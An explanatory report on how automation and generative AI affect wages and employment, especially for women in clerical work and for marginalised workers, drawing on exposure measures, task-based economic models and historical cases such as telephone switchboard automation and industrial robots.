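# Automation, wages and job loss: the effects on women and marginalised workers, and how industry has responded

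## What counts as displacement, and who is meant by industry

Automation is the use of a machine or program to do a task that a person did before. Employers have automated factory work with robots, telephone exchanges with switching equipment and offices with computers. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, they have also had generative AI, software that writes, summarises and converses. As of 2026, many firms run it as agents, programs that carry out a chain of steps with little supervision. People disagree about how many jobs and how much pay will be lost, and who will lose them. Women are central to the debate because they hold most clerical jobs (office support work such as secretary, receptionist, bookkeeping clerk and data entry clerk).

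People who debate automation often count different things as displacement. A lost job might mean a dismissal or a post left unfilled after someone retires. A worker may also keep the job but earn less or find the work harder.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study technology and work usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, which are single pieces of work such as answering a call or reconciling an invoice. On this view, a new technology alters the demand for workers by changing the tasks within an occupation, and it may take over some while leaving others alone (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*).

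O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, groups medical receptionists with medical secretaries. O*NET OnLine's *Medical Secretaries and Administrative Assistants* lists 15 tasks for the group, each with an importance rating. Answering telephones and directing calls rates highest, at 91. Scheduling appointments and completing insurance claims both rate 88, greeting visitors and sending them to the right person 87, interviewing patients to fill in their forms 86, and bookkeeping 80. The description of one task, compiling charts, still refers to a "typewriter or personal computer".

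If a clinic installs a voice agent that answers the phone and books appointments by itself, that is automation. If a program fills in insurance claims and the receptionist checks and corrects them, that is augmentation, because the tool makes a person better or faster at a task they still do. The distinction is less firm than these definitions suggest, since augmentation can also eliminate jobs. If two people work on claims and a program doubles their speed, the clinic needs only one of them unless it has more claims to process.

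Tasks can also move from one person to another, as when a manager types a letter that a secretary would once have typed. *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, an occupational profile by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, attributes part of the weak outlook for secretaries to software that lets other staff prepare their own documents.

### How an exposure score is built

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or help with. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, built a score in a fairly typical way. They took the O*NET task list for each occupation, generally 20 to 30 tasks, and asked AI models (among them ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to reason through what percentage of each task AI could perform. Then they averaged the percentages, giving more weight to the more relevant tasks:

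exposure = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the percentage of a task that AI could do and w is the weight of that task. Suppose AI could do 80% of the receptionist's telephone work, 70% of the claims and 20% of the greeting (these percentages are invented). With the O*NET importance ratings as weights, the score over those tasks is (91 × 80 + 88 × 70 + 87 × 20) / (91 + 88 + 87), or about 57%.

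The estimates depend heavily on which AI the rater has in mind. Dominski and Lee asked for estimates at five stages of the technology, from machine learning before ChatGPT to agents. Customer service representatives scored around 50% with the first public chatbots and above 80% with later models that reason step by step.

In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* combined five such measures, three theoretical and two based on observed use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The agency ranked occupations on each measure, took the median of the theoretical ranks and the median of the observed ranks, and used a clustering algorithm to sort 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. A "very high" rating is therefore relative to other occupations and does not correspond to a particular percentage of tasks.

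These inputs have two weaknesses as forecasts. The theoretical measures are based on AI no better than that of mid-2023, which is a long time ago for this technology. All five also treat an occupation's tasks as independent. If a clinic needs a person at the desk to deal with a frightened patient, that one task may keep the whole job in place, but it counts in the score only for its own weight. The agency warns that its categories do not separate automation from augmentation and do not forecast employment or wages.

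A high score can come before job growth as well as job loss. When tasks pass from people to machines, demand for labour falls, which economists call the displacement effect. But cheaper output can also bring in more customers, and the extra production raises demand for labour, which is called the productivity effect. Which effect is larger varies by occupation. TechInformed, a technology news site, picked out two jobs that the agency rates as very highly exposed. The agency projects that between 2025 and 2035 employment of customer service representatives will fall 5% and employment of web developers will grow by nearly 4%.

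Demand can also grow for reasons that have little to do with AI, and the receptionist's own occupation is the clearest case. The Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI* reports on 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed. Their combined employment fell 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total US employment rose 0.8%. Medical secretaries have gained from the expansion of healthcare, and employment in the other 17 occupations fell 1.6%. Clinics might have hired even more medical secretaries without AI, so its effect can't be measured from headcounts alone.

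Data covering a longer period have the same problem. *Algorithm and Eve*, a policy brief from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that employment grew faster between 2012 and 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The OECD did not attribute this growth to AI, and the data end in the year ChatGPT was released.

### Four outcomes and where each one shows up

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer cuts the job or closes the workplace, not because of personal conduct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), the official American count, covers wage and salary workers aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. There were 7.4 million such workers between 2023 and 2025, up from 6.3 million in the 2021–23 survey period.

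That count does not show which technology, if any, led an employer to abolish a position. It also leaves out the self-employed, so a freelance transcriptionist whose clients have all switched to speech recognition is not counted as displaced. It covers only one of the four outcomes that people tend to treat as the same thing.

It does cover layoffs. The quickest data on layoffs come from the notices that the federal WARN Act requires American employers to give workers and the state before a mass layoff. *Mass-layoff Notices* (Revelio Labs, 2026) explains that the law applies to businesses with 100 or more full-time workers that plan to lay off at least 50, and that they must give 60 days' warning. A clinic that lays off two receptionists therefore files nothing. The displacement survey does cover such workers, because it reaches people at home as a supplement to the Current Population Survey,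 for which interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month. Of the displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years, only about 45% had received written notice of any kind, and among those who lost their jobs for lack of work, 32% had. But the Bureau runs the supplement only every other January, so a job lost in February 2024 would not have been recorded until January 2026.

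Employers can cut jobs without displacing anyone by leaving vacancies unfilled. When a receptionist retires, for example, a clinic might buy a booking system instead of hiring a replacement, and the person it would have hired never learns of the job. Employers have many chances to do this. The Bureau expects about 358,300 openings a year for secretaries and administrative assistants, an occupation of some 3.5 million people, mostly to replace workers who change occupations or leave the workforce. Payroll records show the fall in headcount, but headcount alone doesn't show whether people quit or were fired.

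Job adverts show employers' decisions more directly. Wang and colleagues sampled 9.4 million postings from all US online job postings between January 2021 and June 2025, and used a language model to extract the tasks in each advert and judge whether generative AI could substantially speed them up. From the third quarter of 2023, the average exposure of advertised work to generative AI fell. About 52% of that fall came from firms advertising different jobs, about 39% from firms rewriting the tasks in jobs of the same kind, and the rest from the two happening together. A simple count of adverts would have missed the rewriting. However, adverts don't cover people who stay in the jobs they already have.

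For those who stay, pay can fall or stop rising, for instance because more people now compete for the remaining tasks. This is hard to observe because it takes data that follow the wages of the same people or jobs over time, and payroll records are the best source. The Current Population Survey collects earnings from only part of its sample, and Dominski and Lee found their wage results noisier than the rest for that reason. The displacement survey's pay figures describe people who lost a job and found another. Among re-employed full-time workers, about 49% were earning at least as much as before, down from about 62% in the survey two years earlier.

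The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits, is the broadest and least specific measure of pay. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, calculates that workers received 50.4% of US gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026. The better-known official series measures compensation against the output of the nonfarm business sector. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts it at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The labour share can fall while wages rise, if output grows faster than pay. Over the year to the third quarter, real hourly pay rose 0.7% and output per hour rose 2.4%. The labour share also does not show which workers lost ground, or whether AI had anything to do with it.

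Hours and working conditions may well change first. Dominski and Lee argue that firms unsure about a new technology will often keep their staff and adjust their hours first. Household surveys are useful for detecting this because they cover hours, part-time work and second jobs. Comparing the winter of 2022–23 with that of 2024–25, Dominski and Lee found that occupations whose exposure had risen more also had shorter hours in the main job, lower employment and higher unemployment. These are associations, and other things were happening to the same occupations. Surveying people also avoids a problem with counting jobs, since one person can hold several, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) points out. A receptionist who takes an evening job because the hours in the first are too short to live on adds one to the number of jobs.

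Changes in working conditions are the hardest to track, and most of what researchers know about them comes from asking workers directly. In OECD surveys from early 2022, workers in finance and manufacturing who used AI were generally very positive about its effect on their working conditions, though many reported a faster pace and some worried about how much data their employers collected. Clinic receptionists are one group whose conditions could worsen. In the O*NET data, 43% of respondents deal with unpleasant or angry people every day, and in a 2024 Bureau of Labor Statistics survey only 43% of medical secretaries could control when they paused. If a voice agent takes the easy calls, the receptionist may get the difficult ones back to back for the same wage, a change that wouldn't appear in layoff notices or payroll files.

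### Women and marginalised workers

Occupational segregation is the concentration of women and men, or of ethnic groups, in different occupations. Secretarial work is an extreme example, as nearly 97% of the Americans doing it in 2004 were women, according to KLKN-TV's *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce*. Because of segregation, software designed without reference to sex can still affect women and men very differently. Averages can obscure segregation. The OECD found that women and men have roughly equal exposure overall, even though women are heavily over-represented in clerical work. Exposure scores also miss differences within an occupation. In the OECD's example, a woman in an entry-level science job and her more experienced male colleague get the same score.

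Marginalised workers are those with weaker bargaining power or protection because of race, migration status, disability, age or informal employment, meaning work not covered by contracts, payroll taxes and labour law. Many belong to more than one of these groups, and many are women. The data also cover these workers least well. Informal workers appear on no payroll, and the displacement count excludes the self-employed. Even for employees in the official survey, the Bureau publishes no re-employment rate for any group with fewer than 75,000 displaced workers, so the tables omit the rates for small minorities. Because of these gaps, a lack of recorded harm to marginalised workers is weak evidence that they are unharmed.

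The harm from losing a job depends partly on how well the worker could recover, which researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, call adaptive capacity. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that they think limited savings, advanced age, scarce local opportunities and narrow skills reduce it.

### Who "industry" is

"Industry" here means AI developers, employers and trade associations, whose interests only partly overlap. AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the models and earn more when other firms use them more. Employers use the models in place of staff or alongside them. They save on wages but also bear the cost of any law on layoffs. Trade associations, such as the US Chamber of Commerce, lobby for their members. Some companies belong to two of these groups. Amazon, for example, sells AI and has a very large workforce.

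The meaning of an executive's prediction about AI and jobs depends partly on whether the company sells AI or buys it. Wang and colleagues note that senior executives at Anthropic, Amazon and Ford have publicly linked AI to a reduced need for some white-collar staff, but caution that such statements are not systematic evidence. Anthropic sells AI, so its forecast is both a warning and a claim about how capable its product is. Ford buys the technology, so its forecast is closer to a statement about future costs, and investors will hear it that way. Developers also hold much of the evidence, since the two measures of real AI use in the Bureau's exposure categories come from Anthropic and Microsoft.

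Policies also affect these groups differently. A token tax, which is a tax on AI use measured in the units of text that models process, would fall first on developers, who might not be able to pass it on to customers. A stricter duty of advance notice would fall on employers and cost developers very little, at least directly, so a developer gives up little by supporting one. A trade association may represent both kinds of firm, along with many small businesses that would rather have neither rule.

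## How automation can lower pay

In many older economic models, better machines raise wages because each worker produces more with them. Since 2018 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have argued that machines that take over tasks affect wages differently from machines that help people do them, and can lower pay even while the economy grows. Their task model is now the usual starting point for research on AI and wages, and much of the disagreement is over what to add to it.

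### The task model step by step

Suppose that everything an economy produces depends on a long list of tasks, and that buyers spend the same amount on each. Machines do a share I of the tasks and people do the rest, 1 − I. The labour share is then 1 − I. With Y for total output and L for the number of workers, the average wage is

W = (1 − I) × Y / L

If output per worker is $100,000 and machines do 40% of the tasks, the labour share is 60% and the wage is $60,000. Wage growth equals the growth in output per worker plus the change in the labour share, all measured in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes when the changes are small. Automation raises output per worker (the productivity effect) and lowers the labour share (the displacement effect).

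If the machines' share of tasks now rises from 40% to 45%, the displacement effect is ln(0.55/0.60), or about −8.7%. The 5% of tasks that machines take over is a twelfth of the tasks people used to do, and the same number of workers now compete for those that remain.

The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machines are. If they do the newly automated 5% of tasks for 20% less than people did, the saving on those tasks is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 in log terms. Output rises by about 0.05 × 0.22, or 1.1%, and wages fall by about 7.6%.

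Wages would stay unchanged only if the machines were far cheaper. The saving, 0.05 × ln(labour cost / machine cost), would have to reach 8.7%, which happens when machines cost roughly 17% of what labour costs. For a given number of tasks, wages therefore fall most when the machine is only slightly cheaper than a person. Employers still have a reason to install it, but the economy gains almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies". A clinic's voice agent could be one if it costs nearly as much as the receptionist did and books appointments no better. Very capable AI could still lower wages, because it would also take over more tasks.

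This first-order estimate holds capital and labour fixed and applies the initial 20% saving to all the newly automated tasks. But as a fixed stock of machines covers more tasks, machine time becomes more expensive, reducing the saving. If machines suit all the newly automated tasks equally well, output rises by about 0.6%, not 1.1%, and wages fall by about 8.1%. The estimate also omits new tasks for people, additional capital and growth in demand for particular products, all of which could raise wages.

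In this model, wages adjust until everyone has work, so "displacement" means only that tasks move to machines. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which models how automation affects public services, uses the word in the same sense. Where wages are slow to fall, some of the loss will appear as unemployment instead of lower pay.

### Which groups lose, and how losses spread

An average wage can hide very different outcomes. Suppose the workforce in the same example is split into two equal halves, clerical workers and everyone else, who each do 30% of the economy's tasks, and the machines take all their extra tasks from the clerks. If clerks can do no other work, their share of tasks drops from 30% to 25% and their pay falls by about 17%, while everyone else's rises by 1.1%. If clerks can move freely into the other jobs, competition lowers pay there until both halves earn the same,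 and everyone's pay falls by 7.6%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call this spreading of losses a ripple effect. It shifts part of the loss from people whose tasks were automated to workers whose tasks were not. A former receptionist who applies for shop work, for example, adds to the competition for those jobs, which helps the shop but hurts the other applicants. How much of the loss clerks bear therefore depends on how easily they can change occupation.

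In countries with few protected jobs, the effects of automation can spread to informal work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) models an economy like those of Latin America, where about half of workers are informal and firms import their AI. When AI replaces formal workers in the model, the informal sector's share of the workforce grows. The model has a single representative household, so it cannot show which workers bear the loss.

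To estimate the effect on real groups, Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a measure of how many of its tasks each group had lost. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022) they divided American workers into 500 groups by sex, education, age, race and whether they were born in the country. For each group they added up, over all industries, the product of three numbers:

task displacement = sum over industries of (share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (how concentrated the group is in the industry's routine jobs, relative to the average) × (fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)

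Routine jobs follow explicit rules, which earlier machines and software could copy. In an invented example, a group earns 40% of its pay in banking and is 1.5 times as concentrated in banking's routine jobs as the average worker. If automation cuts banking's labour share by 10%, banking adds 0.4 × 1.5 × 10%, or 6 percentage points, to the group's task displacement.

They then regressed each group's change in real hourly pay between 1980 and 2016 on its task displacement. In the simplest version, the coefficient was about −1.6, so a group with 10 percentage points more displacement had wage growth about 16 percentage points lower. Task displacement alone accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in wage growth between groups. The relationship remained when they controlled for the decline of unions and for firms' market power.

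The regression compares groups with one another, so it misses any productivity effect that raised everyone's pay equally and can't show whether automation lowered pay overall. The measure also relies on falls in an industry's labour share, which can have other causes, so the controls for unions and market power matter. Acemoglu and Restrepo use a fuller model to add the productivity and ripple effects back in, but those estimates depend more on the model's assumptions.

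### Automating the jobs that pay above the market

The simple model assumes that workers with the same skills earn the same everywhere. In practice some employers pay more, perhaps because of a union agreement or to keep people from leaving. A wage rent is the difference between this pay and what the worker could earn in another job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms aim automation at the tasks with the highest rents, because replacing a person there saves the most.

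Suppose a bank pays a clerk $30 an hour, the clerk could earn $24 elsewhere, and a machine can do the work for $27 an hour. If the bank buys the machine, it saves $3 an hour and the clerk loses $6. The economy is $3 worse off, because the machine costs $27 and frees up an hour of work worth only $24 elsewhere. If the bank had been paying the clerk $24, it wouldn't have bought the machine.

Using American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups. Lost rents make up a fifth of that contribution, or about a tenth of the whole rise. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimate that the waste from automating high-rent jobs cancelled 60–90% of automation's productivity gains over the period. These are large claims from a model of the whole economy, and they depend on its assumptions about where rents exist. They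 could help explain why decades of new machinery changed relative pay so much but raised average pay so little.

The same research found that automation narrowed pay gaps within the groups most affected because the better-paid members lost their wage premium.

### Which tasks the machine takes

The discussion so far has covered how many tasks machines take, and from whom, but not how difficult the tasks are. David Autor and Neil Thompson, both at MIT, think difficulty is important too. In *Expertise* (2025), they argue that automating a job's easy tasks can raise its pay and reduce the number of people employed in it, while automating its hard tasks can lower its pay and increase employment.

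The argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that a person can do any task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it. The second is that whoever holds a job must be able to do every task in it that a machine does not. If software removes the hardest task, people with less expertise can now do the job, and their arrival pushes pay down. If it removes the easiest task, the people who remain spend their time on work that fewer can do. They earn more, but some of their former colleagues no longer qualify.

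Accounting clerks and inventory clerks are the main example. In 1980 both occupations did a lot of routine work that computers could do. Software took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with the discrepancies and judgement calls. Scanners and stock systems took over tracking and pricing from inventory clerks, work that had needed training, and left them with counting, stocking and weighing.

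| | Average real hourly pay, 1980 | 2018 | Number of workers, 1980 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | $13.07 | $18.17 | 1.62 million | 1.11 million |
| Inventory clerks | $14.30 | $12.43 | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |

Inventory clerks' pay fell 13% even as their numbers rose 175%, while accounting clerks' pay rose 39% and their numbers fell 32%. Measuring the effect of computers by job counts alone would miss the fall in inventory clerks' pay.

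Autor and Thompson tested the idea using data on 303 occupations from 1980 to 2018. To rate the difficulty of tasks without relying on their own judgement, they looked at the vocabulary used to describe them. Words that are rare in ordinary English but point clearly to one field, such as technical terms in plumbing or engineering, counted as signs of expertise. Autor and Thompson then compared task descriptions from a 1977 government dictionary of occupations with those in O*NET in 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared, stayed or arrived. According to their summary in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise a job required was associated with an 18% rise in its pay, while employment moved in the opposite direction.

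The number of tasks mattered separately. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more. Occupations that lost tasks shrank, as one would expect from the task model, but Autor and Thompson found no fall in their pay. The number of automated tasks is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to pay in any one occupation. This finding doesn't refute the task model, because in that model pay depends on all the jobs that a group of workers can do.

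The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that software may instead have made each accounting clerk so productive that firms needed fewer clerks to do all the bookkeeping they wanted. Their model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's work responds strongly to its price. The inventory clerks are harder to explain that way. The growth of online retail surely raised demand for them, but higher demand alone should have raised their pay.

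AI's effect on a medical secretary's pay depends on which tasks it takes over. If it takes over insurance claims, which require training, and leaves the greeting and directing of patients, more people can do the remaining work and pay will tend to fall. If it takes over routine calls and leaves disputed claims, pay could rise for those who can handle them, though the clinic may need fewer of them. The job could have the same exposure score in both cases. In Autor and Thompson's account, routine tasks were often the most expert part of basic clerical and record-keeping jobs, and when computers took over those tasks, pay fell and more people could do the work. In clerical jobs with more discretion, computers usually took over the supporting tasks.

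### Bargaining power

An employer can also use the option of automating to hold down pay, even if it never automates anything. In the task model, competition sets wages and there is no bargaining. When a worker and an employer do bargain, the wage depends on what each would get if talks failed, and being able to buy a machine improves the employer's alternative.

Suppose a worker produces $40 of value an hour and could earn $24 elsewhere. If the employer would earn nothing without the worker, there is $16 to share, and an even split gives a wage of $32 and a profit of $8. If a vendor then offers a system that would do the job and leave the employer $10 an hour after costs, the employer will no longer accept less than $10. Only $6 is left to share, so the wage drops by $5 to $27, although the worker still does the same tasks.

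Ripple effects also weaken the worker's bargaining position. If displaced clerks crowd into the other jobs this worker could take, and pay there falls from $24 to $20, the worker's negotiated wage falls from $32 to $30 when the employer has no machine to use instead.

This kind of loss lowers the labour share, so in industry data it can look like displacement. The difference matters for policy because retraining does not help a worker whose tasks have not changed. A union contract or a minimum wage might help, though either could also give the employer more reason to buy the machine.

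### The case that AI will raise wages

Wages fall in the worked example partly because it holds the stock of machines fixed. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* assumes instead that a small country can rent as much capital as it wants at a world price. Then the same shift from 40% to 45%, with the same 20% saving, raises the average wage by about 2%. The owners of machines earn the world price whatever happens, so competition between firms passes the whole saving on to workers. Output per worker rises by about 11%, but this requires about 25% more machines. If the stock grows by only about a fifth, wages stay roughly level.

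This is a strong argument, since investment does respond to profit, and current spending on data centres shows how fast it can. But the argument is about average pay. In the example with two halves of the workforce, if the country can rent its extra machines at the world price but clerks still cannot change occupation, clerks' pay falls by about 8% while everyone else's rises by about 10%.

The argument from new tasks is older and has more historical support. Autor and Thompson's examples include web designer, which American statistical agencies did not recognise as a job before 1990, and data scientist, which they did not recognise before 2018. Montes-Rojas and colleagues review research by Autor and others, which found that most American workers are now in occupations that did not exist in 1940. In the worked example, new tasks that brought people's share back to 60% would cancel the displacement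 effect, and wages would rise with output. New work also tends to pay well. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which reports research by Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, attributes the premium to the scarcity of people who know how to do it.

But the new jobs often go to people other than those who lost the old ones. Autor and Thompson point out that few displaced factory workers became programmers. In the Industrial Revolution, working-class living standards took five decades to start rising. A clerk who loses her job at 55 gains little from an occupation that appears 15 years later.

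Cheaper goods and services help everyone who buys them, including people whose work AI doesn't affect. If AI makes translation or tax advice cheaper, a cleaner who buys them can afford more on the same wage. In the task model, this is part of the productivity effect. The gain is smaller for people who spend most of their income on rent and food, unless AI makes those cheaper too.

People could stay employed even if AI were better than them at everything, because firms choose between people and AI based on relative cost. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms that combine the two, makes this explicit. If AI does twice as much in an hour on every task but costs three times a person's hourly wage, the person is still cheaper for the same work. As long as computing power is scarce, firms will save it for the tasks where it is worth most.

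But the same reasoning limits pay. If the price of an hour of that AI falls to $10, a person who does half as much in an hour can compete only at $5 or less. Comparative advantage keeps people in work, but it does not guarantee that they earn enough to live on. Autor and Thompson treat a future in which machines make human expertise economically worthless as one of the two scenarios worth planning for.

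Finally, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which producing AI takes labour, so workers move between sectors as AI improves and their wages diverge. Nobody produces AI if its productivity is below a certain level. Above a second, higher level, AI has replaced every worker it can substitute for in making final goods. Between these levels, the effect on each type of worker's wage depends partly on how much of that type of labour AI production requires.

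### The quantities that decide it

Much of the disagreement between models comes from the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, which measures how readily firms swap one for the other. An elasticity of 3 means that when AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use 3% more AI per worker. Cheaper AI makes firms want more workers if the elasticity is low, and fewer if it is high enough. In a textbook model with a fixed stock of ordinary capital that earns a third of national income, cheaper AI reduces demand for workers when the elasticity is above 3.

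Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, builds a model of this type and finds that AI raises wages. He calls the elasticity needed to reverse this result "empirically implausible" because it lies well above standard estimates. The result depends on those estimates, and an agent that carries out a whole chain of steps may replace people more readily than past machines and software did. Montes-Rojas and colleagues model a 1% fall in the price of AI and find that formal employment and wages grow more strongly if AI complements formal workers, while demand for formal labour weakens if it replaces them.

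A second elasticity, between tasks, works in the opposite direction. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as firms collect data. If an economy can't do without any of its tasks, automation keeps confining people to fewer of them, and in the long run the displacement effect exactly cancels the productivity effect, so wages stagnate. If tasks can readily replace one another, automation may eventually stop. Displacement then ends, but the machines keep improving and wages keep growing.

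Demand for the product also matters, especially for jobs. In Fofanah's *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), a simulation of 300 workers and 25 firms, AI systems apply for vacancies alongside people. Wages are fixed, so only employment can adjust. When AI costs 70% of a human wage and customers respond only weakly to lower prices (an elasticity of demand of 1.5), unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. With an elasticity of 4, it rises by 0.7 percentage points because firms grow enough to keep most of their human staff.

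Fofanah also found that unemployment rose more when AI was more expensive. At a demand elasticity of 2, AI that cost 70% of the human wage raised unemployment by 4.1 points, and AI that cost as much as a person raised it by 9.2. In the second case, firms dismissed nobody, but they gave most of their openings to AI, which applied to several firms every period. The AI also saved them no money with which to expand. He chose stylised parameters, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Much the same mechanism makes so-so technologies bad for wages in the task model.

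## What robots, switchboards and office computers did to workers

It is hard to measure how much automation has lowered pay or employment, because employers choose when and where to automate. A firm may buy robots because its orders are growing, or replace clerks with software because it is already in trouble. The best studies from before generative AI address this problem by comparing places or workers whose circumstances were similar until the machines arrived.

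### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s an operator connected each telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. By 1920 AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, was the country's largest employer. Its operators were almost all young, white, American-born women. Mechanical switching let callers connect their own calls by turning a dial. AT&T's regional companies installed it one city at a time, and by 1940 it served more than half the network.

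Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this staggered timing to compare 261 smaller cities that converted by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that had not. They dated each city's first conversion using AT&T's archives and thousands of newspaper articles. Some of the timing looks close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, converted in 1939. Larger cities generally converted first, so they controlled for population, and they checked that young women's employment had followed the same trend in both groups beforehand.

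After a telephone switchboard was automated, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50–80%. About 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women disappeared almost at once. Because operators changed jobs often, the loss may have removed a possible first job for as many as 10–15% of the women in some age groups.

The women already working at the switchboards were the worst affected. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next, using family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to trace those who had changed their surnames on marrying. They then compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators whose city had converted were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, about a third below the usual rate. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be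 working at all. The effect on younger operators' employment was smaller and less certain, partly because many of them would have left work anyway.

Those who kept working were about 10 percentage points more likely than operators in other cities to have switched to a lower-paying occupation, and the occupations they held paid about 5% less. These figures describe the typical pay of an occupation, not what each woman earned, because the census did not ask about wages until 1940. Feigenbaum and Gross also describe a government survey of 78 displaced operators, whose experiences in the first year varied. The telephone company had taken back 18 of them, some at exchanges in other cities, and 33 had found work in other industries, including shops and offices. Many had been unemployed in between and ended up on lower wages.

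Young women who reached working age after the conversion fared much better. Their employment rate did not measurably change, nor did the shares who were married or in school. The other jobs they took depended on their age.

| Change after a city converted, among working young women | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Share working as telephone operators | −1.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Share working as typists, stenographers or secretaries | +0.5 points | +0.6 points |
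| Share working in restaurants | +1.2 points | +0.4 points |
| Typical pay of the occupations they held | −1.9% | −0.2% |

Women in their early twenties took office jobs that paid about as well as switchboard work, while many teenagers waited on tables for less. So although there was no effect on employment, the youngest lost a little pay.

The finding is also imprecise. The best estimate of the change in young women's employment is close to zero, but the margin of error is so wide that it almost includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs. The wage data are weaker still. They come from a single census, and Feigenbaum and Gross cannot rule out a 10% rise or fall in young women's wages.

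Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the recovery happened because employers found new uses for women the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before, as when doctors began to hire medical stenographers. Cheaper telephone service does not explain the recovery, because AT&T usually raised its rates after a conversion. Dialling also saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone, and in this respect mechanical switching resembled the so-so technologies of the task model.

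In cities that depended on manufacturing, which mostly employed men, and in cities hit hardest by the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after the local telephone exchange was automated. New jobs appeared where employers had a reason to hire women and customers for what they produced.

### Office computers

The secretarial jobs that absorbed would-be operators were later partly automated too, as word processors and personal computers took over much of the typing, filing and bookkeeping. No study isolates the effects of office computers as clearly as the switchboard study did, because there was no pair of cities like Lawrence and Lowell to compare. Firms everywhere bought computers over the same few decades and used them for many purposes at once.

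Studies that measure investment in computers have not found that it reduced employment overall. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, did not find that American areas whose industries invested more in information technology lost employment or pay between 1990 and 2007. If anything, wages there grew slightly faster. A study of Dutch firms, discussed below, found that workers lost earnings when their employer invested in automation but not when it invested in computers.

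This is hard to reconcile with the falling number of accounting clerks. One likely explanation is that computers helped some office workers and replaced the work of others, so losses among typists and gains among analysts cancelled out in the totals. Another is that employers could shrink a typing pool by not replacing those who left. Neither would show up as a loss for a firm's existing workers as a whole, even if it removed a common route into work for women.

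Many women did better than the decline of clerical work might suggest. Since the 1980s, women in rich countries have moved out of routine work more than men have, and large numbers have entered professional and managerial jobs. But much of this change happened between generations, as it had with the operators. A girl leaving school in 1970 might have become a secretary, while one leaving in 1990 could go to university and become an accountant.

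Secretaries themselves rarely made that move. Allison Elias of the Darden School of Business traces this to the 1950s and earlier, when employers expected women to leave when they married and so gave them limited administrative work. Someone who began as a clerk would "never really cross over to the managerial ladder", she says in The Irish Times' *Women at the sharp end as AI takes over administrative roles*.

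Other women moved into lower-paid jobs or stayed in the same jobs on worse terms. Autor and Thompson found that pay fell in some basic clerical jobs. Economists call the overall pattern polarisation, in which the number of jobs falls in the middle of the pay scale and grows at the top and bottom. Because some women gained and others lost, an average for all women hides both effects.

### Industrial robots

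Industrial robots are machines that firms can reprogram to do several physical tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without an operator. The number in the United States quadrupled between 1993 and 2007. Most were installed in factories, so most of the jobs they replaced were held by men.

No data show how many robots each American town had, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated exposure from the industries in each of 722 local labour markets. In its simplest form, the calculation is

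predicted robots per worker = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs) × (robots the industry added per worker)

If a tenth of an area's workers make cars and carmakers add 50 robots per thousand workers, the area's exposure rises by 5 robots per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo used how quickly the same industries in Europe had adopted robots, to avoid counting those that American firms bought for reasons specific to the United States.

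Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with areas with no exposure to robots. The fall in employment was roughly six jobs per robot. The losses spread beyond factories because people who had lost jobs or pay spent less on local shops and services.

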